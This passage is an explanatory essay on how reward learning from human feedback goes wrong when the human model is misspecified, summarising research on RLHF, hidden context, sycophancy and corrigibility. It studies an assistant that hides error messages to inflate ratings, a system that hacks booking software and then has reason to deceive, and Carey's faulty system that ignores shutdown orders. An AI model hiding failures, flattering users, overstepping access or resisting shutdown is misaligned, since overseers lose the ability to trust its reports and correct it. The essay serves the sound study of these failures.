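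P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options, with β set to 1. The developers adjust the scores to give the recorded choices the highest possible probability.

In the last step, the developers train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The trained model should maximise

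expected score − λ × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution, which multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r/λ) and then rescales. If one answer scores 1 more than another, its relative probability rises 2.7 times at λ = 1 and about 22,000 times at λ = 0.1. With a weak penalty, even small errors in the scores matter.

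According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people's preferences are never circular, that a single number captures how good an answer is, that only the difference between two answers' numbers affects the choice, and that it makes no difference who the rater is. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the language model on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO still has no account of whose preferences count.

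### Two groups of raters

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sleep better. It can reply with a bare list of tips, a list with explanations, or an essay. Sixty percent of raters like short answers and rank the three in that order. The other 40 percent want reasons, so they rank the explained list first, the essay second and the bare list last. For simplicity, each rater always picks whichever of two answers they rank higher.

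The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for the explained list, 1.24 for the bare list and 0 for the essay. Neither group ranks the answers in this order, and the scores predict the wrong size for every majority.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bare list or explained list | 60% | 42% |
| Bare list or essay | 60% | 78% |
| Explained list or essay | 100% | 82% |

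A majority prefers the bare list to each alternative, and the bare list can also have the highest average value. If the first group values the bare list at 3, the explained list at 1 and the essay at 0, and the second group values them at 0, 2 and 1, the bare list averages 1.8 and the explained list 1.4. Yet with λ = 0.1 and a base model that gives all three answers equally often, the trained chatbot would give the explained list about 95% of the time.

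The explained list scores highest because every rater prefers it to the essay. If the developers had not collected comparisons with the essay, the bare list would have scored 0.41 higher than the explained list. The comparisons with the essay, which no rater likes best, therefore determined which of the other two answers the chatbot gives.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a passing error of judgement. They prove that a flexible enough reward model, trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another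 answer. In the sleep example, this is 70% for the explained list, 60% for the bare list and 20% for the essay.

Borda count does not reflect how much each rater gains or loses. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are high-income students who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose these high-income students make up 80% of raters and lose 1 unit each from the extra text, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant yields an average gain of 1.2 units, but its fitted reward is 1.4 lower than the reward for leaving the grant out.

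Raters can also gain by lying. If the raters who like short answers falsely ranked the explained list below the essay, the bare list would get the highest score.

When hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the fitted ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data.

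They also tested a partial remedy on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Some raters had judged which of two answers was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. A standard reward model trained on both sets of judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Their alternative gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. When they ranked answers by the low end of that range, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher for only 13% of the prompts, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the average of the range was worse than the standard method, at 32%, so the improvement came from using the low end. These figures are for reward models, and a finished chatbot might behave differently.

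In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much users could lose from the single-judge assumption. They assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula individually, with values between 0 and 1 and a rationality parameter β. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best possible average value, which is a fifth when β = 10. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, and in the sleep example it would choose the bare list. RLHF's worst case is far worse when the trained model has to stay near the base model. The possible loss then grows exponentially with β or has no limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs. These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much ordinary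 users lose.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers who want to model the groups separately would need rankings of three or more answers, because comparisons of two can't identify the different types of rater. Similarly, single lunches didn't reveal Nora's two goals.

The language model can introduce a further error even if every rater fits the Bradley–Terry formula. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses DPO as a search for the least wrong reward function among those the language model can express. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in this search. Researchers have identified several faults in the Bradley–Terry model and proposed alternatives, but *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) still presents it as the assumption on which RLHF rests.

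### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can also misjudge an answer because they cannot see some of the system's work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, and a rater who sees only the log.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and doing nothing 0. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the rater values a silent log at −0.6.

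| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF would train the assistant to hide errors, a fault Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. With these numbers, hiding errors stops increasing the assistant's reward only when the rater thinks at least five in six silent logs hide a failure.

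Too much suspicion leads to a different fault, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. In another example, an empty log means that an installation succeeded, but the rater suspects that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant learns to prove that it did the work by printing a long log, even though the rater dislikes reading it. Lang and colleagues prove that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, any policy that RLHF wrongly favours over the best one must show at least one of these two faults.

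Developers might be able to fix this by including the rater's beliefs in the human model. In four small simulated tests, doing so produced the best behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. The remaining obstacle is identifiability, because different reward functions can explain the same ratings. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was set to suppress errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the values of the two outcomes. A reward function that gives a huge value to success with errors suppressed, and a low value to success without suppression, therefore explains the ratings as well as the correct one does. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

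Nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes representing a belief as a shorter list of features that the rater thinks the behaviour had, and attaching the feedback to the behaviour the rater believes occurred. The work is still theoretical.

### How optimisation enlarges a bias

Flattery is an example of how the final training step can affect behavior when the reward contains a small error. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees with it 20% of the time. If raters' preference for agreement raises the score of agreeing answers by 1, the ideal trained model agrees 40% of the time at λ = 1 and 93% at λ = 0.25. If the base model agreed only 1% of the time, the ideal trained model would agree less than 3% of the time at λ = 1.

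Shapira and colleagues prove that, when optimisation is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When optimisation is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if the average agreeing answer scores lower. They found score gaps favouring agreement in many of their tests and propose subtracting a calculated penalty from the score of agreeing answers. This method works for biases that developers already know about. For other biases, developers depend on the KL penalty to keep the trained model close to one they trust.

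### Why the KL penalty may not restrain a strong optimiser

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty can fail when the base model only imitates the people the developers trust. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it can't rule it out. The imitator still predicts the person very well, with a KL divergence of only 0.01. A trained agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only about 4.6 (ln 100) from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the trusted person.

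Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator with the same kind of hypothesis class and prior as AIXI. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that specifies x. Let U be the utility function that the agent maximises, and E an event that has never happened before. When E happens, for any target value v below the best possible there is a policy that beats v and whose KL divergence from the imitator is less than a fixed multiple of

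K(U) + K(E) + K(v × the imitator's probability for the history so far) + d

where d is a small constant. All these values are expected values according to the imitator's own predictions.

The proof uses hypotheses much like the magic strings that could distract AIXI. For every program in the class, there is a longer one that behaves identically until E happens and then starts maximising U. Both programs predict the past data equally well, so the longer one gets less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must assign a probability of about one in a million to a sudden switch to the policy that maximises U. An agent can then follow that policy for any length of time with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, even if no trusted person would behave that way.

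More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The problem can also arise without mis-specification, when the imitator's model class contains an exact model of the trusted person.

Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral as the base model. A program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave half the maximum reward, and because these exchanges were short, more of them fit into the conversation. The agent used most of its budget on the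 first few silences, after which the base model also predicted more silence. With a budget of 10, the agent used the same strategy with moderate success.

A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. The result supports the claim that a strong optimiser can push an imitator into simple, unnatural behaviour with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't test the theorem's most alarming step, in which the simple behaviour is a near-perfect plan for maximising reward. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

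Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If three of those hypotheses give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and the agent can't take that action under any finite KL budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the pessimistic imitator restrains the agent at least as well as the trusted policy would. But the proof requires the true policy to be in the hypothesis class, and nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

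### Dragan's argument about the training target

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) addresses why language models would need a crude model of raters if they learn so much about people from text. When she began working on the problem in 2015, she worried that a robot told to clean a room might knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone cared about it. She no longer worries much about that, because a language model can now predict that the owner would object.

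She is concerned that developers train the system on a reward learned from feedback rather than using this prediction as the training target. People often give feedback that doesn't match what they want. In one of her examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the booking software and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up. The system could have predicted that the user would disapprove of the method, but the training still rewards the system for using it.

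Dragan thinks a capable system in this position would have a reason to deceive people. If it can predict that they would stop it, it gets more reward by hiding what it is doing. A system that wrongly thought people approved would have no reason to hide, so people would have more chances to correct it. Her argument assumes that the system can pursue its learned goal competently in situations unlike its training. Her argument also explains how a model can predict human wishes well and still act against them.

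### Asking the model

Dragan calls it promising to ask a language model what people want and use the answer as the target, but she showed her audience why this wasn't ready. She asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if actually improving their lives were very costly. When she asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, it answered no, because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked for only a yes or no, it answered yes.

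Larger studies have since found the same weakness. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models personal conflicts from an online forum and asked who was at fault. They varied the format of the request, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Across the structured formats, verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Trivial changes to the story altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same question was asked again. Changes were most common in ambiguous cases, so the figures don't imply that the models' verdicts on clear wrongs are unstable.

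The four models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The form of the question biased the answers to some degree in every configuration. In one test, each model answered whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 on a scale where 0 means consistent answers and −1 means always answering "no".

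GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly consistent on this test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, it favoured, by 0.42, whichever answer affirmed the question. More reasoning changed these biases but did not reliably remove them, although Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small ones. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that wording and order also shift human moral judgements, and says it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models.

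Huang also got more consistent answers by having the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model then classified. The classified decisions agreed well with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The flips that Dragan showed therefore come partly from the yes-or-no format, and developers can get more stable judgements by asking for free text. But Huang measured consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong about what people want. A developer who used such answers as a training target would still need to check them against people's judgements, which also depend on what people can see and how they are asked.

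## Broader hypothesis classes and detecting a bad fit

A capable learner could notice that its human model predicts poorly and add better hypotheses, as a person would after seeing a straight line miss a curve. This might make mis-specification temporary. Widening the hypothesis class can repair the learner's predictions, but it works much less well for the values the learner infers.

### Widening the class

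Bayesian updating can't detect a bad fit by itself because, as Berk showed, it can settle on the least wrong hypothesis in the class. The learner needs a separate test of whether any hypothesis predicts the data as well as it should. This is easy for the coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. A fair coin has about a one in 500,000 chance of alternating perfectly for 20 tosses, and an 80% coin has an even smaller chance. A learner that checked this could reject both hypotheses and add one in which each toss depends on the last. It would then predict every toss correctly.

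The objection therefore succeeds for predictions, provided the learner has enough data and can find the right hypothesis to add. Values are harder because the learner can test a human model only against behaviour. In the salad example, no test of fit would give a learner a reason to switch between the two-sub-agent model and the one-agent model.

A learner that can change its own hypothesis class could also narrow it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that modifies itself to do well on a narrow measure. The agent discards concepts such as consent and harm because it can score well without them. When people correct it for causing harm, it treats their corrections as noise or isolated exceptions. This is a theoretical argument, not an observation of deployed systems.

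### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour would reveal a person's values to a learner whose class has been widened to include every conceivable human model. They call the human model a planner, and it covers all of the person's skills, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if together they produce her policy. They assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, which rules out a shortage of data.

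Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the given policy.

Suppose a customer takes coffee from the drinks machine in the mornings and tea in the afternoons. She prefers tea all day, but in the mornings she presses the left-hand button out of habit. The table gives this explanation and three others.

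| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | Best drinks for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Tea all day | By habit in the morning, by preference in the afternoon | Tea, then tea |
| Rational | Coffee in the morning, tea in the afternoon | Takes what she values most | Coffee, then tea |
| Anti-rational | Tea in the morning, coffee in the afternoon | Takes what she values least | Tea, then coffee |
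| Indifferent | Nothing | Takes coffee, then tea, whatever the rewards | Any |

All four predict her choices perfectly, but they imply different actions for an assistant. Swapping the buttons was enough to distinguish a simple habit from a simple taste when the class contained only those two, but it isn't enough in the broader class. If she kept pressing the left-hand button after the swap, her choices would still fit both a rational customer who values whatever comes from that button in the morning and an anti-rational one who hates it.

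A learner in this position can't guarantee a low loss by choosing its actions carefully. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

### Why simplicity does not favour the intended explanation

Learners usually get around results like this by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, as AIXI's prior does. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

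Running a compatible planner on its reward function generates the policy and takes very few extra instructions. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

The last three explanations in the table come close to this limit because each adds only a few instructions to the policy. The rational explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational explanation reverses the sign of these rewards, and its planner picks the action with the lowest. The indifferent explanation sets every reward to zero, and its planner just returns the policy.

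The intended explanation is probably longer because, unlike the policy, it has to specify which of the customer's choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the three simple explanations take 1,020 bits each, and the intended one takes 1,100. Each simple explanation then has 2^80 (about 10^24) times the prior weight of the intended one. Since all of them predict the same behaviour, this ratio never changes.

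The intended explanation also has an opposite, made by reversing the signs in both its planner and its reward function. The opposite predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. If it is 5 bits longer, it will always have 1/32 of the original's weight, even though it recommends the worst possible actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for programming languages that can express simple operations, such as changing a sign, in a few instructions. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the intended explanation is longer. In support, they mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation of someone's behaviour would have to account for such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change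 their minds after hearing an argument, so selecting one explanation adds information about whoever selects it.

The conjecture is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on it. Suppose a person's behaviour did come from a short list of values and a short list of biases. The shortest program for her policy might then combine the two lists, which would make the intended explanation about as short as the others. It still couldn't be much shorter than they are, so the learner would be undecided instead of confidently wrong.

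Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the simple explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude them but allow mixtures, such as a customer who is indifferent in the mornings and perfectly rational in the afternoons.

### Extra assumptions about people

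People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they hope that a small number would be enough for a learner.

We can easily rule out the anti-rational customer by assuming that nobody consistently picks what they value least, and the indifferent one by assuming that people value something. Choosing between the remaining two requires a more specific assumption, such as that people don't care which button a drink comes from.

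Knowing a person's particular bias can also help. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two rewards lie near a hole, and a rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows she is an optimist can tell which one she values more.

Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If she were a computer program, reading the code could show whether she was using the cards or his behaviour. With a human brain, researchers would first have to work out which activity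 represents the cards and which represents the opponent.

A robot can remain unsure of a person's goal even when its assumptions about her are accurate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a person who is almost perfectly rational and whose true goal is among those the robot considers. Suppose one action is best for goal A, and that same action ties with another as best for goal B. If the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely and sees her take the action that suits both, its confidence in A rises only to about 67%, however close she is to perfectly rational. It would have to watch more of her choices to become surer.

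### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could work out people's biases for itself. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounting. Each type came with and without random noise, for twelve in all. The learner used a neural network that could imitate many ways of planning, rather than a fixed human model.

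Shah and colleagues needed assumptions to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The first was that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. An anti-rational explanation can satisfy this assumption, so they added one of two others. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards in 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, which it used to learn how the person planned. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They built in this assumption by first training the network on simulated optimal behaviour, then letting it adjust.

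Each method's score was the reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, as a share of the most it could have collected.

| How the learner modelled people | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed they were optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed they were Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned their biases, assuming they were close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned their biases, with most rewards known | 89.5% |
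| Learned their biases with neither extra assumption | 2.6% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best. It correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves in new grids, against 63.6% for the version that assumed near-optimal behaviour. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. This is direct evidence that a learner can improve its predictions by widening its hypothesis class without getting any closer to the person's values.

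With the extra assumptions, learning the biases improved results by 7 to 10 percentage points over the Boltzmann model. However, a neural network plans only approximately, and when Shah and colleagues replaced it with a nearly exact planner, the share for optimal people rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the version with known rewards. They concluded that approximate planning lowered performance by more than learning the biases raised it. But that comparison holds only for some people. The nearly exact planner did badly on most of the noisy types and scored below 10% on two, so its average across all twelve types was 71.9%. The flexible methods were much more reliable, though less accurate at their best.

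Better networks could reduce the loss from approximate planning, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is strong, since real people may have different biases in different tasks. They also didn't test any real people.

### Noticing that nothing in the class fits

A learner that can't find the right hypothesis might still detect that it lacks one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that does this by inferring the rationality parameter β together with the person's values. A high β fits best if some set of values makes her actions look sensible, and a low β fits best if her actions look random whatever she values. β and the rewards appear only as a product in the Boltzmann formula,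 so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the rewards to give β a definite meaning.

Suppose a robot carrying a cup considers only two things a person might want, that the cup stays close to the table or that it stays away from a laptop. The person turns the cup upright, which also pushes the arm down slightly. The robot scores this correction and the two others she could have made.

| Correction | Value if she cares about the table | Value if she cares about the laptop |
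|---|---|---|
| Lowers the cup | 1 | 0 |
| Moves it away from the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| Turns it upright | 0.4 | 0 |

With β fixed at 5, the correction has a probability of 4.7% if she cares about the table and 0.7% if she cares about the laptop. A robot that starts with even odds becomes 88% sure that she wants the cup closer to the table. Now suppose the robot also considers β = 0, which gives every correction a probability of one third, and assigns the two values of β equal priors. It becomes 93% sure that β is 0 and only 53% sure that she cares about the table, so it barely changes its behaviour.

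This caution slows learning when the hypothesis class is adequate. If she had lowered the cup, the robot with a fixed β would be 99% sure after one push that she cares about the table. The cautious robot would be 79% sure after one push and 96% sure after three.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm. When people corrected something outside the robot's hypothesis class, the version that estimated β ended up closer to the behaviour they wanted than the version with a fixed β (p = 0.001). People also reported that the version that estimated β wrongly changed other parts of the task less often. When the correction was inside the class, the two versions did equally well. Estimating β kept the robot from learning a false preference, but the robot still didn't learn the missing one.

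Detection fails when a hypothesis in the class happens to fit. In another test, 12 people moved the arm to keep a cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no way to represent. From one starting position, the robot correctly had little confidence in any of its hypotheses. From a different position, some people's movements also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that these people were protecting the laptop.

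Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as the hypothesis class grows, because a larger class is more likely to contain a hypothesis that explains any given correction. The robot would then need many varied corrections before it could detect that no hypothesis explained them all. A learner that considered every possible planner could never detect a bad fit, since every reward function would fit perfectly.

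### When a robot should obey

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that finds a correction it can't explain could stop and ask for clarification or, in some assistive tasks, ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it is sensible if it was an accidental nudge, but could be disastrous if the person was trying to stop the robot for a reason outside its hypothesis class.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that decides whether to follow each order a person gives it. People sometimes give orders a robot shouldn't follow, as when a child accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual driving. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot uses a correct model to infer the person's preferences from her orders, and then does what is best for her, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. If she isn't perfectly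 rational, it can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

The result reverses when the robot's hypothesis class leaves out something its owner cares about. Suppose a shopping robot knows only about price, and its owner orders the middle-priced of three teas because it is the only one without caffeine. According to the robot's model, the best tea for her must be either the cheapest or the most expensive, so it treats the order as a mistake and brings a different tea. In simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still eventually did as well as possible.

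Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Milli and colleagues widen the range of things a person might value while keeping a noisily rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary without limit, which makes the values impossible to infer.

Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot always obeys. After each order, it checks whether the preferences that best explain that order alone would have led it to do the same thing. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check. If it often fails, it concludes that it is missing something and continues to obey. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were missing.

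### Carey's faulty robot

The mathematical arguments for letting robots use their own judgement assume that the robot has correct beliefs about what the person might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when those beliefs are wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. A shutdown order is evidence about the reward, so a robot that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to obey the order.

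In Carey's example, the system chooses between a safe plan and a risky one. The value of the risky plan depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put the wrong sign in the system's reward function.

| Reward function | Risky plan if θ = 0 | Risky plan if θ = 1 | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (2 − 52θ) | 2 | −50 | 1 |
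| Faulty (2 + 52θ) | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty system prefers the risky plan whatever θ is, so no order can change its preference. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected reward. Even if the person got the maximum of 2 in all the other cases, the expected reward would be −0.6.

An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it. Suppose the person can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the risky plan has begun. The faulty system calculates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it carries on. It is still uncertain about θ, but neither value would make shutting down the better choice.

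The outcome improves if the programmers force the system to shut down on command. The person orders the safe plan, then orders a shutdown if the system starts the risky one anyway. A correct system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected reward is 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown switch doesn't work, it will take that route, because it expects people to sometimes order shutdowns by mistake.

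Carey also tried rewarding the system for shutting down. With a large reward, even a correct system would switch itself off, and the person would get nothing. With a reward equal to what the system expected to get by continuing, the result depended on whether avoiding the switch brought it a tiny loss or a tiny gain.

The 10% error rate is invented, so the example doesn't indicate how often real systems would fail this way. It does show that uncertainty about values leads a machine to defer only if its hypothesis class includes the possibility that the person is right. The trial period might catch this fault, since no value of θ makes the safe plan best for the faulty system. But the trial requires a series of harmless orders first, and Carey's system can do its damage in a single decision. Carey also warns that a system protected against some kinds of mis-specification will still resist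 correction under others.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesian learning, which Wyeth considers promising for agents with limited computing power, lets a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen. An infra-Bayesian one gives a set of distributions and no probabilities for choosing among them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines the expected value of an action under such a set as the worst case:

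value of an action = the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set

The set of probability distributions has to contain every mixture of its members. Statisticians call a closed set of this kind a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the full infra-Bayesian theory also attaches a constant to each distribution.

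A hypothesis of this kind can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify that every second coin toss lands heads and allow any outcome on the others. Reflective oracles gave an agent a grain of truth by adding the agent itself to the class. Here each hypothesis is a set of processes, and the class doesn't need an exact description of the true process as long as one of the sets contains it.

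Suppose option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 that may change from round to round. A cautious agent takes A because B is worth only 0.3 in the worst case. A Bayesian agent that put B's average probability at 0.6 would take B. The cautious agent earns 0.15 more per round than the Bayesian agent if the real probability is 0.35, but 0.35 less if it is 0.85.

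The agent can become less cautious by learning. Suppose its class also contains the narrower hypothesis that B gives a reward at least 60% of the time. If this hypothesis is true, an agent with a good learning rule will eventually average about 0.6 or more. In general, such an agent does roughly as well as the best guarantee that follows from any hypothesis in its class that is true of its environment.

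Infra-Bayesian theory sets the learner an easier target than usual, the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out, related theories compare the learner with the best action for the real environment or the best one in hindsight. If the agent has only the broad hypothesis about B, it can take A forever and meet the infra-Bayesian standard perfectly, even if B gives a reward 85% of the time.

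Somebody also has to choose suitable sets for the agent. Sets that are too narrow exclude the truth, as before, while overly broad ones make the agent turn down almost every opportunity. Computation is another difficulty. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved limits on how much such a learner loses in repeated choices like the one between A and B, but left open when a program could run a suitable learning rule efficiently.

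Planning for the worst case doesn't identify anyone's values either. Suppose an assistant's set of hypotheses includes both the rational and the anti-rational explanation of the customer's choices at the drinks machine. The right drink is worth 1 to her, the wrong one −1, and no drink 0. In the morning, coffee and tea each have a worst case of −1, so the assistant brings her nothing.
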